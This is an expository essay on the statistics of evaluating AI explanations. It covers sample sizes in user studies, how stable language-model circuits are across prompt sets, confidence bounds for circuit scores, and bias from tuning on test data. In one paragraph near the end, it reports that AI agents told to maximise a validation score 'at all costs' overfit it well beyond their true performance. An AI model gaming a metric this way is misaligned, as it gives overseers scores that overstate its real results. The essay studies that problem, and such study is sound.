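An explanation may help a lot on one question and not at all on another. Hase and Bansal describe one film review for which correct predictions rose from three out of six to five out of six, and another for which no method helped. A different set of reviews could have given a different average.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) argue that, in psychology, the results of a comparison of two therapies should apply to other therapists as well as other patients. Likewise, the participants and questions in a prediction test are both samples. The samples are crossed if every participant answers every question.

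Suppose that p people answer the same m questions, each with and without an explanation. The variance of the average gain is

σ²(people)/p + σ²(questions)/m + σ²(noise)/(pm).

The first variance describes how much the benefit of an explanation differs between people, and the second describes how much it differs between questions. The third covers everything else that affects one person's answers to one question. Adding people shrinks the first and third terms but leaves the second unchanged, so the number of questions limits the power a test can reach by adding people.

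Say that explanations raise accuracy by ten points on average. The benefit has a standard deviation of 10 points across people and 15 across questions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 50. The power to detect the gain is then:

| People | 8 questions | 16 questions | 32 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 49% | 71% |
| 50 | 38% | 63% | 87% |
| 200 | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| Unlimited | 47% | 76% | 96% |

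With eight questions, power stays below 50% no matter how many participants there are. The true power would be even lower than the table shows, because the table uses the normal curve, which is too optimistic with so few questions. Eight is a realistic number. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which compares six kinds of assistance with loan decisions, has eight loan requests in its main session.

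As a rule of thumb for reaction-time experiments in psychology, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 stimuli. A later tutorial, *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, says that 52 people would have been a better recommendation for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and that even simple interactions, such as an explanation helping novices more than experts, may need 100 to 200 people. But the total number of observations is a poor guide on its own. In the example above, 1,600 responses give 89% power if 40 people answer 40 questions, and 44% if 200 people answer eight.

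Participants can answer different questions. If 200 people answer eight each, drawn evenly from a pool of 80, the second term becomes σ²(questions)/80 and the power rises from 44% to over 99%, without anyone answering more questions than before. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) used this kind of design for ratings. It divided 85 counterfactuals into 20 overlapping batches of 12 and gave each of 167 people one batch. Hase and Bansal gave everyone the same questions within each type of data, so that differences between questions couldn't favor one method, but they note that this made their intervals wider. Using the same batches for every method would keep the comparison fair and still cover more questions.

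### Counting every response as independent

An evaluator might wrongly treat 200 people answering eight questions each as 1,600 independent results. In the example, this would give a standard error of 1.3 points instead of the correct 5.5. If explanations had no average benefit over the whole population of questions, the evaluator would still report a significant effect 64% of the time, instead of 5%.

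A common remedy is to average each person's answers and analyse the 200 averages. This accounts for differences between people, but the false-positive rate only falls to 61%, because all 200 averages depend on the same eight questions. The result would be valid for those eight questions but weak evidence about others. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments that play recorded calls to primates, warns that testing one animal 20 times gives a sample of one. Testing 40 animals with two recordings supports conclusions about only those two recordings.

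A mixed-effects model accounts for variation among both people and questions. For right-or-wrong predictions, it estimates the log-odds of a correct answer as the sum of the explanation's average effect, each person's ability, each question's difficulty, and how far the explanation's effect departs from the average for each person and each question. The standard error of the average effect includes the estimated variation across people and questions. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) gives worked examples that treat both participants and stimuli as random samples.

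A model with only a difficulty term for each question allows for some questions being harder, but assumes that the explanation helps equally on all of them. Röber and colleagues included a term for each participant but none for the houses, so their p-values don't account for explanations working better on some houses than on others. Even with a full model, eight questions are too few to give a good estimate of how much questions vary. Hase and Bansal rightly resampled both people and questions to get their intervals, but some of their conditions had only three or four people, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

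Tests with model observers usually have many questions but few observers. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the five observers' average gains ranged from 4.8 to 11.9 points. If the five were a random sample of possible observers, that spread would give the overall average gain a margin of about ±3 points, even with a normal approximation. The published margins for individual models are all below one point, so they can't fully account for the choice of observer. This comparison is rough because the figures for the two strongest observers come from about a sixth as many predictions as the others. The ranking of the explained models is more secure, since it hardly changed when Mayne and colleagues left out any one observer (agreement was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1).

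*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) examines whether model observers can stand in for people. It describes algorithms trained to make the same predictions as human participants, and compares which explanations help each group. One comparison uses Hase and Bansal's results, where the human gains have margins of error of roughly nine points. It could therefore reveal a large disagreement between people and algorithms but would probably miss a small one.

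## How much do findings about a model's internal circuits depend on the examples used?

In a prediction test, the observer sees only a model's inputs and outputs. A circuit explains what happens in between by naming the internal parts that perform a task. Researchers use examples both to find the circuit and to score it. Having too few makes the score imprecise, as with any method, but it can also change which circuit researchers find.

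### How researchers find a circuit

A language model such as GPT-2 contains attention heads, which move information between words, and larger blocks that process the information at each word. Researchers call a connection between two of these parts an edge, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which starts with a set of prompts for one task. In indirect object identification, for example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For each prompt, researchers change what passes along an edge, often by substituting its activity from a prompt with different names, and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls. They average the effect over all the prompts and rank the edges. The circuit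 is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%, on separate prompts.

EAP-IG, a popular shortcut, estimates all the effects at once from how sensitive the output is to small internal changes.

The choice of prompts matters at the averaging step. The table below shows invented effects for three edges on five prompts. The rule keeps any edge whose average effect is at least 0.20. In the last column, a second copy of prompt 3 replaces prompt 1.

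| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The original prompts give a circuit of A and B, and the altered set gives A and C. B's average fell by only 0.03, but that took it below the threshold. C matters a lot for one prompt and not at all for the others, so whether the circuit includes it depends on how often that kind of prompt appears.

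The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap. It divides the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J = (edges in both) / (edges in either).

The two circuits above share one edge out of three, so J is 0.33. Borderline edges can lower the index even when a circuit has a stable core. Suppose 10 edges always pass the threshold and another 20 each pass half the time. A typical circuit then has 20 edges. Two such circuits share about 15 edges and contain about 25 distinct edges between them, which gives an index of 0.6.

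### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is an estimate calculated from a sample, and that researchers should report its variance like that of any other estimate. They tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", where the model must complete a range of years with a later year.

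They varied the data by drawing 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts, generating new datasets of the same type, and paraphrasing the prompts. The circuit error below is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The last two columns average only the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three tests.

| Change to the data | Overlap (J) | Circuit error | Overlap, shared five | Error, shared five |
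|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% | 0.80 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample. The published averages, in the first two columns of figures, aren't fully comparable across tests because subject-verb agreement had no paraphrasing test. Circuits for that task had errors of 74% to 80% in the Llama models, which raised the average error for the other two tests. On the five cases shared by all three tests, paraphrased prompts and new datasets have almost the same error, while the gap in overlap between the bootstrap and the other tests is wider than in the published averages.

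It is less clear that resampling caused the gap. A bootstrap dataset leaves out each of N original prompts with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, so it contains about 63% of the distinct prompts and repeats some of them. Paraphrasing changes the data less because it keeps the content of every prompt, but a new dataset replaces every prompt. A plain average varies about as much between bootstrap datasets as between new datasets of the same size, which is why statisticians use the bootstrap. The new datasets should therefore have produced roughly as much disagreement as the bootstrap, but they produced far less.

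The errors suggest that the original prompts for indirect object identification differed from the new ones in some way that affected the results. In the base Llama model, bootstrap circuits had an error of 66%, compared with 15% for new datasets, but the circuit from the original prompts, with no resampling, already had an error of 65%. Those prompts came from a ready-made dataset, while the new ones came from a generator. For subject-verb agreement, the original prompts came from a generator too, and the gap in overlap for the Llama models is only about 0.11, against 0.32 on the shared five. Bootstrapping one of the generated datasets would be a fairer test. It would probably still show some instability, since even the new datasets gave an overlap of only 0.75.

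### Settings and a threshold for stability

Changing the method's settings also changed the circuits. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on the instruction-trained Llama model, varying how they scored edges, how they combined scores across prompts and what they substituted for an edge's activity. They compared each circuit with a median circuit for the task. On the greater-than task, the overlap ranged from 0.086 to 1, yet six of the seven circuits reproduced the model about equally well, with an error of 19% or 20%.

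The choice of edges wasn't random, however. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings together in GPT-2 Small and collected 330 circuits, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The most common edge was in 92% of the circuits, the tenth most common in 62% and the fiftieth in 49%. These frequencies are more informative than a single circuit because they show which edges appear in nearly every circuit and which depend on the settings.

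Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap between bootstrap circuits, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the level for calling a circuit stable. Any fixed level is problematic because this score depends on circuit size. If two seven-edge circuits each have one edge the other lacks, they score 0.75 and fail, but two 100-edge circuits can each have 11 such edges and pass. GPT-2's circuit for subject-verb agreement scored 1.00, but under most settings it consisted of a single edge. Two circuits that each contain a random half of the model's edges would score 0.33 by chance.

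### Unstable, or one of several?

Circuits found using different sets of examples can overlap little because of sampling noise, which more examples would reduce. Low overlap can also occur because several circuits in the model work equally well, or because the model uses different circuits for different inputs. More examples won't remove either of those causes.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found strong signs of several equally good circuits. The models had to copy a sequence, so that after seeing A B C D and then A B C again, they should output D. The researchers drew the tokens (words or pieces of words) from four bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits in each of five Pythia language models, 75 in all. Each extraction used 64 to 256 examples, with separate validation and test splits.

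The circuits had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences did not appear to reflect specialization when the researchers tested each circuit on every band. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers report that, depending on the model, the test had 80% power only for advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also trained six small models that used different parts for two versions of a task, and their procedure detected the difference.

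The result depends on removing every connection outside the circuit. A common alternative keeps all outgoing connections from any part the circuit uses. This alternative raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 points and hid most of the differences between circuits.

Rai and colleagues found cases where the inputs did matter. They made 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and used 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 to test it. They then tested circuits from one variant on another. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. One model's circuit for recalling the first object in a list reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour on that task, but only 27% when the question was about the eighth object.

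They counted a failure only when the loss exceeded the noise in the test scores. They estimated that noise by bootstrapping the test prompts, which leaves out the noise from choosing the 600 discovery prompts. Some of the narrower failures might therefore disappear if they repeated the discovery step, though a drop from 93% to 27% is unlikely to.

The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether each would work on the other's examples. The median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs where both did, 0.55 where only one did, and 0.45 where neither did, all well below 0.8. An evaluator who wants to know whether two circuits do the same thing should test each on the other's examples.

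A high score on a mixed dataset can also be misleading. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour. A circuit found using only addition problems scored −0.17 on the box questions. Most of the mixed circuit's edges came from the two single-task circuits, so averaging over the mixed dataset had combined two mechanisms into one circuit that appeared faithful.

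### Finding the stable edges

The simplest check is to search for the circuit again using new examples. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein models detect repeated sequences, did this five times, with 500 counterfactual pairs each time. This works well if a program can generate the examples, but when people have to write them, the evaluator usually has to reuse existing ones.

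Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete prompts at random, find a circuit from the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep only the edges that appear in nearly every circuit. For indirect object identification, they started with 100 prompts, deleted each with 95% probability, leaving about five per run, and kept the edges that appeared in more than 90% of runs. On a separate test split of 100 prompts, the resulting circuit had 58% fewer edges than an ordinary one and was still 100% accurate. On two similar tasks, the reductions were 38% and 75%.

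The method provides a mathematical guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to nine of the prompts would leave the decisions on those edges unchanged. This protects against a few odd prompts but doesn't cover a new sample, which would replace all 100.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use the bootstrap to filter edges. In two combinations of model and task, 9.1% and 6.5% of edges changed sign across ten bootstrap samples, seeming to help in one sample and hurt in another. The filter keeps an edge if an interval around its average excludes a fixed threshold. They calculate this interval as the average ± 1.96σ/√10, where σ is the standard deviation across the ten bootstrap averages. But σ already estimates the standard error, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. Drawing 1,000 bootstrap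 samples would narrow it further, even with no new examples. The filter may still be useful for ranking edges, but it doesn't give 95% confidence. On validation data, the filter improved one measure of circuit quality in all six comparisons and worsened another in four.

Some selections are stable with very little data. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) picked the 10,000 most important elements for fine-tuning a model on school mathematics problems. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ten examples led to 95% of the same choices as 100 did, and 50 led to 98%. If the smaller sets were part of the 100, the agreement is somewhat higher than it would be with separate samples. The number of examples needed depends on how many candidates lie close to the cut-off. An evaluator can check this by repeating the selection on subsamples.

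### What a score for a circuit estimates

Once a circuit is fixed, the evaluator has to score it. In July 2026, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, set out a statistical framework for this, known as CIF. The evaluator first states which inputs the claim covers and which interventions, meaning which internal parts to change and what to put in their place. Each test draws an input X and an intervention I and produces a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the average over both populations:

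θ = E[Y(X, I)].

An evaluator can score a circuit by restoring its normal activity while the model processes a corrupted prompt, then measuring the share of the model's normal behaviour that returns. If the model's preference for "Mary" is 3 on the normal prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after the restoration, the score is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

The result can depend on which interventions are used. Asiaee compressed a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and compared it with the original while swapping some internal values for those from another image. One compressed version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%, so either figure is hard to interpret without the swapping rate.

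### The number of tests

CIF's simplest interval uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses θ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²).

A margin of five points therefore requires 3.689/0.005, or 738, tests. With 100 tests, the margin is 13.6 points. The normal approximation would require at most 384 tests for a five-point margin, but Hoeffding's interval is valid for any sample size and any distribution of scores in the range.

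For a five-point margin, 738 tests are enough only if the evaluator fixes that number in advance. Someone who checks after every few tests and stops when the result looks good has many chances to be misled by noise. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. It lets the evaluator check as often as they like and stop at any point. One way to construct it is to divide the 5% error allowance among all possible checks, giving about 3% to the first, 0.8% to the second and smaller amounts to later ones. With this method, a five-point margin takes 4,172 tests.

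A second construction needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little. For each candidate value of θ, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that the candidate is wrong. If the candidate is right, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval excludes any candidate against which the gambler reaches $20. Suppose every test scores 1 and the candidate is 0.95. Each result is 0.05 above the candidate, so at CIF's maximum stake of one half, the money grows by 2.5% per test and passes $20 after 122 tests. Asiaee's program, which starts with smaller bets, took 125.

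Asiaee applied both constructions to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, with a limit of 2,000 tests.

| Circuit | Average score | Tests to show at least 90%, Hoeffding | Tests to show at least 90%, betting | Tests to show at least 95%, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 96.4% | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 95.9% | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 heads | 97.0% | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
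| 11 heads | 97.1% | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 heads | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

About 100 tests are enough to show that any of these circuits scores at least 90%. Ranking them is harder because their scores span only 1.3 points. After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding margin is 7 points, which is too wide to support any ranking. The betting margin is about 0.5 points, and the intervals for the 3-head and 13-head circuits still overlap, though a paired comparison might separate them.

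In the digit experiment, merging internal units and deleting units at random gave results 3.3 points apart in a paired comparison. The margin was 6.7 points for the Hoeffding interval and 1.6 for the betting interval, so the data supported a difference only under the betting interval.

### Aiming tests at failures

An evaluator who finds a weakness in a circuit will want to test that weakness further, but a plain average of the results would then make the circuit look worse than it is. CIF corrects this by weighting each result by the probability of its intervention in the stated population divided by the probability of that intervention in the test.

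Suppose 10% of interventions are difficult and score 0.2 on average, while the rest average 0.95. The true average is 0.875. If the evaluator raises the share of difficult interventions to 40% of the tests, the unweighted average falls to 0.65. Weighting the difficult ones by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the others by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 restores it to 0.875. To keep any weight from becoming very large, CIF always draws a fixed share of tests from the original population.

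The correction keeps the estimate valid but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of tests needed. When Asiaee aimed tests at earlier failures, showing that a compressed network scored below 70% took a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 under ordinary sampling. Showing that a better network scored at least 90% took 3,800 tests, compared with 1,217. Each median comes from only five runs, so the difference between 118 and 88 could easily be chance.

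### More interventions on the same inputs

Hoeffding's formula assumes that every test has a newly drawn input as well as a newly drawn intervention. An evaluator with 20 prompts could run 37 interventions on each and have 740 tests, apparently enough for a five-point margin. But suppose that the circuit's average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, and between interventions on one prompt with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is then

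√(15²/20 + 20²/740) = 3.4 points,

and almost all of it comes from the choice of prompts. The true margin is about 6.7 points, and an interval of ±5 would contain the true value only about 85% of the time. Unlimited interventions would reduce the margin only to 6.6 points. With 740 different prompts and one intervention on each, it would be 1.8.

Extra interventions on the same prompts can show more precisely which parts matter for those prompts, and one clear failure disproves a claim that the circuit always works. But these interventions can't show how common such failures are among other prompts, or whether different prompts would have led to a different circuit.

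Testing more prompts also doesn't show whether a finding extends to other models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous word in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained with nine random seeds. These heads emerged at about the same point in training, roughly 1,000 steps in, but their positions in the network were much less consistent. A list of the heads in a circuit may therefore be accurate for one model but wrong for another that differs only in its seed.

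## What happens when settings are chosen on the test examples?

The standard errors and tests described so far assume that the evaluator fixed each method's settings before scoring it. An evaluator with only 100 examples may instead try ten prompts on all of them and report the best score. That score will usually be too high, even if the evaluator does everything else correctly.

### Why the best score is too high

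Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 100 test examples and reports the highest score, and every prompt produces faithful explanations 80% of the time. Each score has a standard error of four percentage points, so one prompt might score 77% and another 85%. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will score about 86%. On new examples it would score about 80%, like the others.

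Statisticians call this inflation selection bias. Write s for the standard error of each score and c for the average position of the largest of k draws, measured in standard deviations. For k equally good settings,

selection bias = c × s.

This treats the ten errors as independent, but the prompts share the same 100 examples. If the sample happens to contain many easy ones, all ten scores rise together. Over repeated samples that shared luck averages out to zero, and only the luck peculiar to each prompt raises the winner's score. If the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ, the peculiar part has variance (1 − ρ)s², so

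selection bias = c × s × √(1 − ρ).

For a true score of 80%, the bias in percentage points is:

| Settings tried | c | 100 examples, ρ = 0 | 100 examples, ρ = 0.8 | 1,000 examples, ρ = 0 | 1,000 examples, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Trying 100 settings instead of ten raises the bias by only about 60%. Having 100 examples instead of 1,000 more than triples it.

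An evaluator can estimate the correlation ρ by counting how often two settings give different results. Two settings with the same pass rate p disagree on a share q = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of examples. With a pass rate of 80% and a correlation of 0.8, they disagree on 6.4% of examples. Real correlations may be lower. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.6, as do their figures for models from an automated search over network designs. At a correlation of 0.6, choosing among ten prompts on 100 examples would give a bias of 3.9 percentage points.

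Equally good settings are the worst case. Suppose instead that the true scores of the ten prompts vary with a standard deviation of three points, and that ρ is 0.8. On 100 examples, the winner will score about 5.4 points above the average prompt. About 4.0 of those points are a real improvement, so the tuning was worth doing, but the other 1.4 are bias that inflates the reported score.

With very small samples, the bias can make a useless method look useful. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated datasets of 40 samples, split into two classes, with random numbers in place of gene measurements. The classes didn't differ, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, and recorded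 the lowest error for each dataset. These errors averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other. For both kinds, more than a fifth of the datasets gave an estimate over 20 points too low.

### An experiment with 36,000 models

Textbooks forbid tuning on test data, but researchers do it, often because the official test labels are secret and they have to use the validation split for both tuning and testing. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures how much harm this does.

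The study used two image benchmarks, MNIST-1D (simplified digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and three language tasks from GLUE. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another; in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical. For each benchmark, the researchers tested eight models, with 30 runs per model. In each run they drew a new random split of the data, trained the model with 30 randomly chosen combinations of settings, and picked the best combination twice, once by validation score and once by test score. This produced 36,000 trained models in total.

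Inflation here means the difference in test score between the winner chosen on the test split and the winner chosen on the validation split. Both winners come from the same 30 trained models, and the two splits are the same size, so neither split is a better guide to which settings are best. The average difference therefore measures only selection bias.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Inflation, range over eight models | Standard deviation between runs |
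|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 points | 0.21–0.29 points |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 points | 0.76–0.97 points |
| MRPC | about 750 | 0.99–1.58 points | 1.21–1.41 points |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72–1.56 points | 1.76–2.54 points |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.26–2.81 points | 1.75–2.73 points |

For 30 equally good settings with independent errors, the formula gives an inflation of about 4.2 points on RTE and 0.47 on CIFAR-10. The measured averages are much smaller, at 1.8 and 0.12, probably because the errors are correlated and some settings really are better than others. On CIFAR-10, the same setting scored best on both the validation and test data in nearly half the runs, so those runs had no inflation.

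Fregonara and colleagues also scored the CIFAR-10 winners on 2,000 newly collected images. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%, so the advantage had disappeared.

In 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, and Fregonara and colleagues describe it as comparable to ordinary experimental variation. This is only partly reassuring, because averaging several runs reduces the noise between them but doesn't remove selection bias, which always pushes the score up.

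### Does it change the ranking?

A leaderboard could still be useful if tuning on test data raised every score by the same amount. Fregonara and colleagues made three comparisons to test whether it does.

A control experiment compared the rankings from different runs with every model tuned on validation data, so none of the differences came from tuning on test data. Eight models make 28 pairs, and an average of 2.5 to 7.2 pairs changed order between two runs, depending on the benchmark.

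The next comparison deliberately favored one model at a time by tuning it on the test split, while the other seven kept their validation-tuned scores. Averaged over the 30 runs, 18 of the 40 models moved up at least one place in the ranking.

When every model was tuned on the test split, only two of the 40 models overtook a rival, and each had trailed that rival by no more than 0.3 points before. The best model stayed first on all five benchmarks.

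These final rankings average 30 runs, but most evaluators have one dataset and one set of results. Within single runs, tuning everything on test data instead of validation data changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs. That is 40% to 50% of the number that changed between two validation-tuned runs, so a single ranking of close competitors is unreliable mainly for reasons other than tuning on test data.

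Fregonara and colleagues point out that they tested only random search, which picks each candidate without using earlier results, and only image and text classification. A search that uses earlier results might inflate scores more. They also cite evidence that overfitting may be worse in regression, where a model predicts a quantity. Many faithfulness scores measure the size of an error, so this could matter for explanation methods too.

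### Why large benchmarks have held up

Researchers have reused some test sets for a decade, with less damage than many expected. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, in a replication described by Mania and colleagues. Models were less accurate on the new images, but those that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

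Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test data while they work, and a private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, studied 120 of these competitions and found little sign that competitors had overfitted the public part. Even among the best entries, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy.

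But most of these test sets were large. Roelofs and colleagues list several outliers with big gaps between public and private scores, including one competition with 400 public and 100 private examples and another with 209 of each. With so few private examples, chance alone could produce a large gap, so these cases don't prove that reuse caused the gaps. They do mean that the reassuring evidence is weakest at the test-set sizes common in explanation research. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) treats at least ten thousand test examples as typical when it explains why scoring many finished models at once causes little concern.

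Large benchmarks have other protections. The similarity between models that Mania and colleagues measured reduces the bias, as the formula shows. Overfitting through test set reuse is also harder when there are many classes, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but many tests of explanations have two outcomes.

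In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop and revise models on eight datasets, repeatedly checking their scores on validation data. A second agent, which saw only the training data and a short written summary of the strategy, could largely reproduce the results. A 32-token summary has little room for quirks of the validation examples, so most of the gains must have been real. When the researchers instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10% better at 38 of 102 checkpoints than the score on data the agents had never used.

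Bertran and colleagues also derive a guarantee for an agent that makes 50 attempts and learns only whether each one beat the previous best. With 5,000 validation examples, the scores of up to seven successive best attempts all lie within 4.7 points of their true values, with 95% confidence. With 100 examples, the margin would be about 33 points, which is too wide to be useful.

A benchmark that reports several scores gives developers more ways to find an entry that ranks first. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the leaderboard published an overall score only for entries that set a new record, the final entry falsely appeared to be the best in 49% of trials. When the leaderboard published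 separate task scores for every entry that no earlier one had dominated, this happened in 95% of trials. The attack was deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. But explanation benchmarks often report several measures, as CEBaB does, and a developer who tunes on all of them has several chances to come first.

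### Do the results carry over to explanation methods?

Fregonara and colleagues tuned classifiers, so applying their results to explanation methods is an inference. Their main finding, that rankings hold when everyone tunes on the test data, probably carries over if the methods were tuned by similar amounts and the test set is reasonably large. Explanation studies often don't meet one or both of these conditions.

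Test sets are often smaller than RTE's 509 examples. If the inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, RTE's average of 1.8 points would become 5.2 points on 60 examples. Kostrzewa and Zięba's Breast Cancer data has about that many eligible cases per model, though they avoided the problem by tuning on separate rows. The inflation could grow faster than this as test sets shrink, because noise hides the real differences between settings in a small sample and makes the choice more random.

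Methods are also rarely tuned equally. A steering method has a strength to choose and a written explanation has a prompt, but a simple baseline may have no settings. Suppose methods A and B are equally faithful, with true scores of 80%. The evaluator tries ten settings of A on 100 test examples, with errors correlated at 0.8, keeps the best, and runs B once. If A and B disagree on 20% of examples, A will score higher about 74% of the time. A's lead will be statistically significant in a paired test about 8% of the time, compared with 2.5% if A had only one setting.

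More test examples would make A's false wins smaller but no less frequent. Ten times as many would cut A's head start from 2.8 points to 0.9, but would also shrink the gap needed for significance in the same proportion.

Trying ten settings for both methods makes the comparison fairer, but some methods gain more from selection than others. On RTE, selection raised DistilBERT's score by 2.8 points and RoBERTa's by 1.3. RoBERTa still ranked higher because it was more than 14 points ahead, but the same difference in gains could have reversed the ranking of two explanation methods one point apart.

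Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found a similar imbalance among three classifiers on 13 datasets. When they chose the settings afresh for each split of the data, the classifiers performed about equally well. They then tried a popular shortcut, choosing settings on the first five splits and using the median values for every split. When they used the shortcut only for kernel ridge regression, that classifier appeared significantly better than the other two. When they used it for all three, kernel ridge regression still gained significantly more than one of the others on five of the 13 datasets. Part of the gain came from the median being more stable, not from reusing test data. In a further experiment, the shortcut helped most when the tuning was least reliable.

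Choosing settings on the test examples biases scores upward, and averaging over many such choices doesn't remove the bias. If Wu and colleagues had reported AxBench's scores on the same five instructions they used to pick each steering strength, instead of on separate ones, each concept's score would have been biased upward, and the average over 500 concepts would have been precise but too high.

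### Prompts revised by hand

Prompts are harder to account for than a list of thresholds because people revise them after reading the failures. Suppose a researcher notices that a prompt fails on sarcastic reviews and adds an instruction about sarcasm. This may help on new reviews too. But an instruction that suits only the wording of one failed review raises the test score without helping on new ones. Most revisions probably fall somewhere in between, and the researcher may not be able to tell how much each one will help on new reviews.

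In theory, choosing models in response to earlier test results can cause much larger errors than random search. Mania and colleagues note that for k models chosen in advance, the largest estimation error from n examples grows in proportion to √(log k/n). For models chosen in response to earlier results, it can grow as fast as √(k/n). Evidence from large benchmarks suggests that ordinary researchers stay far below that limit. But a person who reads 60 failures one by one learns much more about the test set than someone who sees only a total score.

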